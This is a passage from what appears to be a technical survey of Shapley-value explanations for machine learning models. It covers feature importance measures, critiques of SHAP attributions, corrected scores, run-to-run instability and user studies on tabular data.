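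More passes don't remove the error from using too few draws in step 3. With squared error, each loss is too high on average by the variance of the output over the absent features, divided by the number of draws. If the algorithm runs on training data, a feature also gets credit for helping the model memorise the outcomes, so Covert and colleagues computed importance on separate test data.

Because the loss depends on the outcome, dividing it among features can reveal faults in a deployed model. Lundberg and colleagues simulated deploying a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, and swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The overall error did not reveal the swap, but the share of the loss attributed to one of the rooms showed when it began. The same method also revealed a real problem, a temporary fault in the electronic records that affected the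 general anaesthesia feature. This monitoring has to wait for outcomes, which might take a day for a hospital procedure but years for a loan.

### Dividing R², variance and predictive power

Other global methods apply Shapley's rule to different totals. The oldest divides a regression's $R^2$ among the features and fits a new model for every coalition. Bell and colleagues use $R^2$ on test data, and fit all the regressions along one ordering of the features in about the time a single regression takes. In their three-feature example, the shares are 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14, which add up to the total $R^2$ of 0.92.

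The negative share comes from the small sample, with 50 rows for training and 50 for testing. In a whole population, adding a feature can't make the best possible predictor worse, so no share can be negative. We calculate a share of about +0.06 for the third feature from the distribution that generated their data.

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, provide confidence intervals for the Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM). A coalition's value is the highest predictive performance that any function of its features could achieve, measured by $R^2$, classification accuracy or a similar score. SPVIM describes the population rather than a particular fitted model, so it suits a hospital deciding which measurements to collect.

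To estimate SPVIM, Williamson and Feng sample coalitions using the Shapley kernel, fit a new model for each distinct coalition, and measure its performance on held-out data. They then solve the same constrained regression as KernelSHAP. If the number of sampled coalitions grows in proportion to the number of rows, the error shrinks at the best possible rate. Their confidence intervals account for error from both limited data and coalition sampling, but are valid only if the fitted models approach the best possible predictors fast enough. When they predicted deaths in hospital, different learning algorithms gave similar importance estimates.

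Shapley effects divide the variance of a model's output and ignore the true outcome. The value of a coalition is the variance that its features explain:

$$w(S)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[f(X)\mid X_S]\big)$$

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) recommends this approach when inputs are correlated, partly because it never gives negative importance. The effects add up to one when divided by the total variance, and *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) presents this as an advantage for ranking inputs.

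But Shapley effects, like conditional SHAP values, can give credit to correlated inputs that the function doesn't use. If the model returns income, and spending has a correlation of 0.8 with income, spending alone explains 64% of the variance and its Shapley effect is half of that, 0.32. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls such credit undesirable.

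### Comparison with permutation importance

Permutation importance is a simpler alternative that doesn't use Shapley values. It shuffles one feature's column, leaves the others alone, and measures how much the model's loss rises. For the model that predicts $x_1+x_2$ when the outcome is $x_1$, the measures give

| Measure | What it measures | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | Average size of the attributions | 0.80 | 0.80 |
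| Shapley effects, before scaling | Share of the output's variance | 1 | 1 |
| SAGE | Share of the model's reduction in squared error | 1 | −1 |
| SPVIM | Share of the best achievable $R^2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling | 2 | 0 |

Permutation importance doesn't detect that $x_2$ makes the model worse, because shuffling replaces one set of irrelevant numbers with another that harms the predictions just as much.

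Covert and colleagues tested whether importance scores predict the performance of models trained on random subsets of the features. For each subset, they trained a new model and added up the scores of the features in the subset. This table gives the correlation between that total and the model's performance. Ablation means retraining without one feature at a time.

| Dataset | Features | SAGE | Permutation | Ablation |
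|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 0.9937 | 0.9918 | 0.9779 |
| Bike rental | 12 | 0.9815 | 0.9798 | 0.9651 |
| Credit quality | 20 | 0.9565 | 0.9571 | 0.2621 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 50 | 0.8611 | 0.8581 | −0.0371 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.4868 | 0.4855 | −0.4536 |

The differences between SAGE and permutation importance are tiny. On the breast cancer data, scoring each gene by how well it predicts alone did slightly better than both, with a correlation of 0.8718. Ablation failed on the larger datasets because other features can usually compensate for the loss of one.

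SAGE had a clearer advantage on the digits when Covert and colleagues retrained models on only the highest-ranked pixels. Scoring each pixel alone worked best for finding pixels with no predictive power.

These experiments did not include mean absolute SHAP. Lundberg and colleagues report that averaging SHAP values from trees gives more power to detect true dependencies than traditional importance measures. If the aim is only to rank the features of an ordinary table by predictive power, the results of Covert and colleagues give little reason to prefer SAGE to permutation importance.

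### Dropping features with low scores

Analysts often use mean absolute SHAP to decide which features to drop. Fryer and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, question this use of Shapley values and give counterexamples in which the axioms are counterproductive for selecting features. One is the taxicab game described earlier, where features still receive credit even though they add nothing once the best feature is included.

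Ranking features by Shapley value can also exclude a feature that belongs in the best subset. Suppose two features are copies of each other and are worth 7 points, whether used alone or together. A third feature is worth nothing alone but adds 3 points when combined with either copy or both. The Shapley values are 4 for each copy and 2 for the third feature. An analyst who keeps the top two features gets both copies, worth 7 points, although one copy and the third feature would be worth 10. This happens because the Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all coalitions, while the analyst needs only the best coalition of a given size.

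Another problem with mean absolute SHAP is that a feature can score zero even when the model's predictions depend on it. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove this for marginal SHAP values in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They construct a function on ring-shaped data that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point in the data.

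A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose the data contain only the rows $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, all equally common, and the model is

$$f(x)=x_1(1-4x_2^2)$$

For all four rows, the output equals $x_1$. To explain the row $(1,0)$, we average over the two orders:

- If $x_1$ comes first, we combine $x_1=1$ with values of $x_2$ from the data. Half of these are 0 and give an output of 1. The other half are 1 or −1 and give an output of −3. The average is −1, so $x_1$ contributes −1.
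- If $x_1$ comes second, it raises the output from 0 to 1, so it contributes 1.

The SHAP value of $x_1$ is therefore zero for this row, as it is for the other three. But without $x_1$, no model could distinguish $(1,0)$ from $(-1,0)$, which have outputs of 1 and −1. The attributions depend on outputs for inputs that never occur, such as $(1,1)$.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling every column of the data independently before computing and averaging the SHAP values. The average then includes combinations of feature values that don't occur in the original data. In the example, shuffling raises the mean absolute SHAP of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every possible combination, the model doesn't depend on that feature for any of them.

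They also cover scores that are small but not zero. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1 and the mean absolute SHAP on shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$, some function $g$ that doesn't use the feature satisfies

$$\mathbb E^*\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big]<d^2\varepsilon$$

where $\mathbb E^*$ is an average over the shuffled distribution. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with an added term for its sampling error, even if KernelSHAP doesn't approximate the exact Shapley values well.

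This bound is too loose to justify most of the cut-offs an analyst might choose. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a squared difference of at most 0.25, so with 30 features the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0003. It also averages over shuffled rows, so when features are strongly correlated, $g$ could be close to the model on average but far from it on real data.

The theorem concerns whether another function can reproduce the model's output, not whether the feature improves accuracy. In the SAGE example, $x_2$ has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.80, but removing it would make the predictions perfect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say better methods exist for eliminating features. A direct check is to remove all the candidate features together, retrain the model, and compare its accuracy with the original model's on held-out data. If two features are copies of each other,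 testing them one at a time would make both look dispensable, although the model needs one of them.

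## Whether Shapley values answer the questions people ask

People use SHAP values for several tasks that Shapley's formula doesn't address, such as choosing which features to drop. A SHAP value is a feature's share of the difference between one prediction and the base value, in the game the analyst has chosen.

The applicant in the loan example probably wants to know how to get a higher score. Someone contesting the decision may ask which facts were enough to determine it. An economist may ask what causes people to default, and a regulator may ask whether the bank's model is acceptable.

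### What would change the outcome

Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution:

$$f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$$

The average output is 0, and a person with $x=1$ scores 2. Since $x$ is the only feature, its SHAP value is +2. A score of 2 is the highest possible, and raising $x$ to 2 would lower the score to 1. But this person might still try to raise $x$ after seeing a positive attribution and an above-average $x$. The attribution correctly gives the difference between this person's score and the average, but it doesn't give the slope at $x=1$.

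Their second example is a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with mean zero. A coalition missing at least one feature has an average output of zero, so the whole prediction is credited to whichever feature is added last. Averaging over all orders gives each feature $f(x)/d$, whatever its own value. If two features have the values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. Adding 1 to the first feature raises the output to 1.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it to 11.

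The features are interchangeable in the product game, so symmetry and efficiency alone force equal shares. Dropping additivity, the axiom Kumar and colleagues present as the problem, would change nothing. Equal shares are also sensible for what SHAP measures, since replacing either feature with its average would reduce the output to zero. They are misleading only as a guide to what happens when a feature changes.

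Comparing the applicant with a well-chosen reference person doesn't solve the problem either. Kumar and colleagues point out that the effect of swapping one input for the reference person's value is only one of the marginal contributions in the average. If absent features in the loan game take the values of one reference applicant, the coalition of income and credit history is worth 65, so giving our applicant the other person's debt would lower the score from 70 to 65. Yet debt's attribution is −4, which suggests that the swap would raise the score.

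Counterfactual explanations address the applicant's question directly by searching for an input that gets the desired outcome. Actionable recourse, a version of this method, searches only among changes the person could make. For the one-feature model, such a search would find that no value of $x$ scores more than 2. Bilodeau and colleagues have also proved general impossibility theorems about using attributions such as SHAP values to infer how a model responds to changes in its input.

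### Which features are enough

Logic-based explanations identify sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their current values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

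Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, set out to compare the output of the SHAP software with exact Shapley values and noticed that even the exact values often disagreed with relevance. One of their small functions works like a lender that approves employed applicants if they have a good income and unemployed applicants if they have good savings. An applicant with a job, a good income and good savings has two minimal sufficient sets, job with income and income with savings, so all three features are relevant.

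If each feature is equally likely to be yes or no, the SHAP values are 0.375 for income, 0.125 for savings and 0 for the job. The job adds 0.25 when it joins income alone and takes away 0.25 when it joins savings alone, and these contributions cancel.

An irrelevant feature can also get the largest attribution. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) show this in *Explainability is NOT a Game* with a function of four yes-or-no features. The function can be read as an alarm that sounds if it is switched on and exactly one of three sensors has a low reading. In the case being explained, the alarm is switched on and all three sensors read normal, so the output is 0. Normal readings on all three sensors guarantee silence whether the alarm is on or off, and no other minimal set of feature values does. The sensors are therefore relevant, while the switch, which gets the largest attribution, is irrelevant.

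To find the switch's SHAP value, we need the chance of an alarm before and after learning that the switch is on, with all 16 combinations equally likely:

| Sensors already known to be normal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm, switch unknown | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Chance of an alarm, switch on | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Contribution of the switch | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

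The switch is equally likely to be added after 0, 1, 2 or 3 sensors, so its SHAP value is the average of the bottom row, about 0.172. The base value is 3/16 and the prediction is 0, so the attributions must sum to −3/16, which leaves about −0.120 for each sensor. The switch has the largest attribution in absolute value even though it is irrelevant.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that such functions exist for every number of features from four up. With numerical outputs, two features are enough. Létoffé and colleagues use a model that returns 1 whenever the first input is 1, and otherwise 1.5 or −0.5 depending on whether the second input is 1 or 0. When both inputs are 1, the first guarantees the output on its own, but it gets a SHAP value of 0 and the second gets 0.25. They also construct continuous models with the same fault,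 so the fault doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

To see how common these conflicts are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible instances. From their counts, we calculate that, across all the functions, this happened for at most 10% of instances, and an irrelevant feature ranked first for at most 0.16%. Most of these functions are arbitrary lists of outputs, unlike anything a model would learn from data, so the figures don't measure how often the conflict occurs in practice.

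### Corrected SHAP scores

Marques-Silva and Huang concluded in 2023 that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed". A year later, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, put the blame on the game alone. Their corrected scores keep Shapley's rule but give each coalition the value

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

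A feature's corrected score is the share of feature orderings in which adding it makes the coalition sufficient. For the alarm, each sensor gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0. For the lending rule, income gets 2/3, and job and savings get 1/6 each. For the two-input model, the first input gets 1 and the second gets 0.

*The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) traces this kind of game to the voting games that Shapley and Shubik studied in 1954, in which a coalition either wins or loses. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient coalition insufficient, so contributions can't cancel, and a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores also work for models that return categories without numerical order, such as types of disease. But they are never negative and always add up to 1, so they don't show how far or in which direction a feature moved the prediction.

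Létoffé and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for computing the corrected scores exactly. Their program, nuSHAP, estimates them by sampling orderings of the features. For complex models, it checks whether a coalition guarantees the prediction only within a finite sample of the model's inputs and outputs.

They compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and the SHAP software on 11 datasets, measuring overlap among the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. They report "essentially no correlation", which overstates the disagreement they found. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. Two random rankings of $d$ features would have an overlap of roughly $2/d$, so the 0.41 on a spam dataset with 57 features is far above chance. Even low overlap would show only that the two games rank features differently,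 not which ranking is better.

### Whether relevance is the right test

The attribution of 0.172 to the alarm's switch is accurate about the model. Learning that the alarm is on makes it more likely to sound, and the positive sign means that the switch counted against the prediction of silence. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and object that an irrelevant feature is never necessary for keeping or changing a prediction, so the sign can't justify the attribution.

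They are right that one low sensor reading would set off the alarm without anyone touching the switch. But this is only true because the switch is on, and if it were off, no sensor reading could set off the alarm. An engineer who wants to know how close the system is to an alarm would therefore want to hear about the switch. Relevance is the right test for an engineer who wants to know what guarantees silence, since the switch doesn't matter to that question.

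This test works poorly when the size of an effect matters. In a linear model with non-zero coefficients and $d$ features that can vary freely, changing any feature changes the output, so only the complete set of features guarantees the exact prediction. Every feature then gets a corrected score of $1/d$, whether it can move the output by 10 points or by a hundredth of a point. Kumar and colleagues criticised the same equal split in the product example, and here it occurs even in a linear model.

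Létoffé and colleagues allow a tolerance, so two outputs count as the same if they differ by no more than $\delta$. The scores can depend heavily on $\delta$. Suppose a model adds two features, one ranging from 0 to 10 and the other from 0 to 1, and both have their highest values. With $\delta=2$, the first feature is sufficient alone and gets the full score of 1. With $\delta=0.5$, neither feature is sufficient alone, and each gets 0.5.

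A guarantee must also hold for every combination of feature values, even a rare or impossible one, so a single impossible combination can make a feature relevant. Checking sufficiency only against the training data avoids this, but it has the same weakness as exact matching for conditional Shapley values. If no other row shares any of the instance's exact values, every feature gets the same score.

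### Causes and contrasts

A SHAP value describes how a model uses an input, whether or not that input causes the outcome. If a model predicts storms from a barometer reading alone, SHAP gives the reading all the credit, but changing the reading would not change the weather. Causal versions such as do-Shapley values can address effects on the outcome itself, provided the analyst knows the causal graph.

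Even when the causes of an event are known, people don't usually want credit divided among all of them. Kumar and colleagues cite social science research which found that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that didn't happen. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a species of beetle grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. To explain how a long-winged beetle differs from a normal one, people prefer to mention the temperature, because long wings require it but can arise with either mutation. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley's averaging conflicts with this preference.

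Suppose a model returns 1 for long wings, and a beetle with long wings lives in the warmth and has the first mutation. When the baseline is a beetle that lives in the cold and has no mutation, Shapley values attribute half of the output to the temperature and half to the mutation.

Merrick and Taly (2019) reply that the reference group should be chosen to match the question. SHAP values computed against a reference $r$ explain why the model outputs $f(x)$ rather than $f(r)$. If we compare the beetle with others that have the same mutation but live in the cold, temperature gets all the credit. If we compare it with beetles that live in the same warmth without either mutation, the mutation gets all the credit. Both answers are clear and correct, while the 50–50 split answers a third question that few people would ask.

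Without a chosen reference, the output is compared with the average output, which may not be a result anyone expected. For example, the alarm's average output is 3/16, but the alarm can only sound or stay silent. Naming the reference group makes an attribution much easier to interpret and takes no extra computation.

### Whether the model is acceptable

Kumar and colleagues argue that people mostly use Shapley-based explanations to judge whether a model's behaviour is acceptable. There is no standard procedure for making that judgement from a list of attributions. If income contributes 26 of the applicant's 70 points, the calculation does not show whether that is too much. Reviewers have to rely on their own expectations, and Kumar and colleagues warn that reviewers may simply approve models whose top features match their intuition.

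Very different models can also have the same explanation. Take two independent features with means of zero, and compare the models

$$f(x)=x_1x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}$$

For the instance $(1,1)$, $f$ and $g$ both return 1, with a base value of 0 and a SHAP value of 0.5 for each feature. For the instance $(-1,-1)$, $f$ still returns 1 but $g$ returns −1. A reviewer who approved one model because of its explanation at $(1,1)$ would have had to approve the other.

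Kumar and colleagues suggest replacing the general question with specific ones. Did an error in the data pipeline affect a certain feature? Does the model depend on a spurious correlation? Is it biased? Would it be more accurate without a certain feature? They accept that SHAP values can suggest where to look but doubt that the values answer any of these questions directly. Some of the questions can be tested more directly. Retraining the model without the feature shows whether accuracy improves, and comparing error rates between groups of people checks for one kind of bias.

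### Measuring what the average leaves out

Some of these failures happen because a single number replaces many different contributions. In 2021, Kumar and her co-authors proposed Shapley residuals to measure how much this average leaves out. For each feature $i$, we write down its marginal contributions to every coalition and put zeros in place of the other features' contributions. We call this list $\nabla_i v$. If feature $i$ adds the same amount to every coalition, the list exactly matches the contributions in a game where only $i$ matters. Otherwise, we find the game $v_i$ whose own list of contributions, $\nabla v_i$, is closest to it by least squares. The residual is the difference:

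$$r_i=\nabla_i v-\nabla v_i$$

In the game $v_i$, the full coalition is worth exactly $\phi_i$ more than the empty one, so the residual belongs to the Shapley value itself and not to some other summary. We calculated it for the loan example as a share of the squared length of $\nabla_i v$:

| Feature | Contributions to the four coalitions | Shapley value | Share in the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
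| Income | 20, 26, 20, 35 | 26 | 3% |
| Debt | −10, −4, −10, 5 | −4 | 33% |
| Credit history | 5, 5, 5, 14 | 8 | 12% |

Income always raises the score by a similar amount, so 26 is a fair summary. Debt's contributions range from −10 to 5, and its large residual indicates that the −4 is not very informative. For the product of zero-mean features, the share is 25% with two features and 80% with ten.

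The residual doesn't show what the reader should believe instead of the −4. Finding that out would require looking at the contributions themselves. The residual also misses any problem that doesn't come from interactions. For example, $2-(x-1)^2$ has only one feature and therefore no interactions, so its residual is zero, but its SHAP value would mislead anyone trying to raise their score.

### Models that SHAP describes fully

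Functional decomposition covers both problems. It splits a model into a constant, a curve for each feature, a surface for each pair of features, and so on:

$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

In the marginal game, the values of these terms at the instance are the interactions from the proof of Shapley's theorem. A feature's SHAP value is therefore its own term plus an equal share of each joint term that includes it. Herren and Hahn (2022) set out this link between SHAP and the decomposition that statisticians call functional ANOVA.

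Bordt and von Luxburg used the same idea in 2023 to work out which models Shapley values describe completely. These are the generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature and have no interactions. In such a model, a feature's marginal SHAP value depends only on that feature's value and equals the height of its curve minus the curve's average height. A dependence plot therefore shows the curve, shifted by that average.

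For the model $2-(x-1)^2$, this plot has its peak at $x=1$. A person who saw the whole plot, and not just their own +2, would know that raising $x$ further would lower their score. For any additive model, the difference in height between two points on the curve is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves from one value to the other. The applicant can therefore use a set of SHAP values from such a model, but not a single value, to answer their question about change.

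When features interact, the dots in a dependence plot no longer follow a single curve. Bordt and von Luxburg propose reporting interactions separately, for groups of features up to a chosen size $n$. With $n=2$, a single pair term, $x_1x_2$, describes the two-feature product completely, and neither feature gets anything on its own. Including all the pairs also makes the explanation longer. With 30 features, it adds as many as 435 numbers to the original 30 for every prediction, and a model with three-way interactions would need more.

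## SHAP on tabular data: adoption, reproducibility and user studies

SHAP is widely used despite these limits, especially on tabular data. In May 2026, the leaderboard page *shap* recorded 12.3 million downloads of the shap library in 30 days from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the standard source of Python software. A year earlier, ClickHouse's *shap* page listed 7.5 million for a month and 301 million in total. The two sites may count differently, so the growth rate is uncertain. For comparison, PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to shap* lists monthly downloads of 17.6 million for LightGBM, a library for boosted trees, and 191 million for scikit-learn, a general machine learning library.

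Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use shap. PyPI Stats warns that its figures may include automated test systems and mirror sites, which copy packages in bulk. Some downloads also come from people installing one of the 298 other packages that code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* lists as depending on shap. But the figures omit people who get SHAP values directly from XGBoost or LightGBM.

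### Why SHAP suits tables

Much of SHAP's success comes from its use with tree ensembles. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux found in 2022 that these models still outperformed deep learning on typical tabular data, and TreeSHAP computes their SHAP values exactly and quickly. XGBoost and LightGBM have built-in functions that return SHAP values, and the shap library needs only a few lines of code to explain a model and plot the result. Table columns also have names that people understand, so a loan officer can make sense of a bar labelled "debt" but not of a bar for one pixel in a photograph.

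Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN could weaken this advantage, because TreeSHAP can't explain them. Analysts who switch to one must go back to sampling or regression, or use a version of the model that produces its own attributions. Trees still seem to be the usual choice in fraud detection and similar work. In 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used LightGBM and logistic regression as the industry-standard models for systems that need fast answers.

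Software defaults differ in the value function they use and the units they report, so two analysts who accept them can get different explanations of the same prediction. XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent value function and, for a binary classifier, explain the log-odds. The shap library's tree explainer uses interventional values if the analyst supplies background data and path-dependent values otherwise. KernelSHAP always needs background data and explains whatever function the analyst gives it, often one that outputs a probability.

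The library may also use fewer background rows than the analyst supplied. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, released in May, logs a message when it cuts the background data down to a sample. Python normally hides messages at that logging level, so many users still won't see it.

### How much explanations change between runs

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much SHAP explanations change when an analyst repeats the calculation. One example is an applicant from German Credit, a public dataset of about 1,000 loans. A model gave this applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the three features with the largest attributions were the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration. In another run with the same model, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

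This applicant is an extreme case. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs, whereas the median applicant in the dataset had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

Explanations can change when someone retrains the model, draws new background rows or samples different coalitions. Hwang and colleagues tested retraining by changing the model's random seed while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. In a separate experiment, they kept the model fixed and drew five different samples of 100 background rows. Five runs give ten pairs to compare for each instance.

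The experiments did not isolate coalition sampling, because the KernelSHAP seed meant to control it had no effect, but the results partly separate its effect from that of the background rows. Three of the four main datasets have at most ten features, so KernelSHAP could evaluate every coalition, and any variation with a fixed model came from the background rows. German Credit has 16 features, and KernelSHAP used at most 1,024 of its 65,536 coalitions. Even when every run used the full training set of 790 rows as background, the top three features differed in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks. Coalition sampling is the likely cause, since the background was the same each time.

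This table shows the results of changing the background sample for FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. The leading feature is the one with the largest attribution in absolute value:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs with different top three | Pairs with different leading feature | Instances where the leading feature changed in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
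| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The German Credit figures may include some variation from coalition sampling. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about serious late payment, rerunning the explanation would have given a different main factor more than 40% of the time.

The attributions changed much less than the rankings. Across the five types of model tested on Give Me Some Credit, the average distance between attributions from 100 random rows and those from the full background was between 0.006 and 0.010 on the probability scale, or at most one percentage point. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in the dataset had serious late payments, so many attributions were probably small, and small errors could reorder them.

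Suppose two features have attributions of 10 and 9.8 points, each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. A single run puts them in the wrong order about 44% of the time, and two runs disagree about the order almost half the time, even though each estimate is usually within about 10% of the correct value. Reporting both numbers with their errors would show that the features matter about equally, which a ranked list does not show.

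On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. Hwang and colleagues also tried Compress Then Explain, a method that chooses rows to represent the whole dataset. With 100 rows, it reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%. Repeating the calculation can be slow, since explaining 9,000 test instances once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

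Replacing the background data with the centres of 100 K-means clusters makes SHAP values more consistent between runs, because the centres vary little, but it can move the values away from the intended ones. On Give Me Some Credit, the K-means attributions were about three to eight times as far from the full-background values as those from random rows. For a decision tree, the top three features differed substantially from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons with K-means and 6% with random rows. Cluster centres define a different game, so agreement between runs isn't evidence that the values are the ones the analyst wanted.

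Retraining generally changed explanations more than new background rows did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. A model trained on a few hundred rows may depend heavily on its random seed. For Diabetes, the 100 background rows were also almost a third of the training data, so different samples overlapped considerably, which would have reduced the variation from the background.

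The rankings were also unstable for confident predictions. On Give Me Some Credit, they sometimes varied more for predictions above 90% or below 10% than for those near 50%.

In a separate test on Arrhythmia, a medical dataset with 278 features, the software kept only ten features in each explanation. Two runs typically shared about five of the ten, and their leading features differed in 34% to 38% of pairs.

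Hwang and colleagues explained their tree models with KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, not TreeSHAP. Interventional TreeSHAP would remove the variation from coalition sampling but not from the choice of background rows. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the same values on every run for a fixed model, but retraining can still change them.

### What to report with a SHAP value

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The first items cover the model, the output being explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline or background data. The next ones cover the value function, the sampling method, the axioms satisfied, and the computing budget and random seeds. The remaining items cover evidence: a check that attributions change when the model's parameters are randomised, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and a list of known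 problems that might apply. The survey does not present the checklist as an established standard.

Its worked example uses TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows to explain a credit model with 14 features. The example describes the computation as exact, with "no sampling error", which is true only for the reference rows used. The shap library's limit on reference rows could have reduced the 1,000 to 100 without the analyst noticing.

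For a single decision, a shorter record can cover the settings most likely to change the numbers. Here is one for the loan applicant, with invented details:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Credit model, version 3; score in points |
| Features | Income, debt and credit history, each explained separately |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Background data | 100 applicants drawn at random from last year's; base value 40 |
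| Estimator and software | 50 reversed pairs of orderings; shap 0.52.0 |
| Repeated runs | Five, each with new background rows and orderings |
| Result for income | Median 26.0 points, range 24.9 to 27.3; ranked first in all five runs |

The last row follows the format suggested by Hwang and colleagues, who report each feature's median attribution, its range of values and ranks, and how often it reaches the top three. Retraining the model in each run would test something different, so the record should state whether the model stayed fixed. An applicant usually wants an explanation of the model that made the decision, while a researcher looking for risk factors should want the result to hold up when the model is retrained.

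### Agreement with people's intuition

Even accurate and repeatable attributions may not help the people who read them. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper included two small tests of whether people divide credit as SHAP does, using participants recruited online. In the first, 30 people divided a sickness score between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score was 5 for either symptom alone, 2 for both, and 0 for neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley value gives each symptom 1 point.

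In the second test, 52 people divided a profit among three men. The profit depended only on the highest score any of them achieved. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned 5 dollars, which the Shapley value divides into 3, 2 and 0. In both tests, the most common answers were closer to SHAP than to LIME or the original DeepLIFT.

These results support Shapley's rule as an intuitive way to share credit in a game that people already understand. The participants knew exactly how each output was calculated, whereas someone reading a SHAP plot usually doesn't know how the model works. The participants also didn't have to make any decisions using an explanation.

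### Decisions and confidence

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy asked 159 participants to judge whether a classifier's alerts were correct, with and without SHAP explanations. Performance did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The explanations influenced how participants reasoned, but the model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence.

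Experts can misread the plots too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP, and surveyed another 197. They found that data scientists overtrusted and misused the tools, and that few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed.

The 2026 study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared explanations based on eight versions of Shapley values with a control condition that had no explanation. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from four public datasets on maternal health, credit, home-equity loans and income, and from real financial transactions. Participants saw the model's score and, except in the control condition, a bar chart of attributions with written reasons. They decided whether each case was risky, rated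 their confidence, and rated each explanation as clear or confusing.

The researchers trained explainer networks for all eight versions so that differences in computing time would not affect the comparison. They assigned the versions at random and adjusted the results for case difficulty and participant experience.

The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from seeing no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average across the explanations:

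| How absent features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Values drawn uniformly from a range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal, whole rows | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Similar cases with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
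| Rows with selected model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the versions changed accuracy significantly, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out useful gains or serious harm. From the reported standard errors, we calculate a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.09 for the odds ratio with ordinary marginal values. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, they would be right between about 55% and 72% of the time with one. For the version that draws each feature separately, the same calculation gives 65% to 80%.

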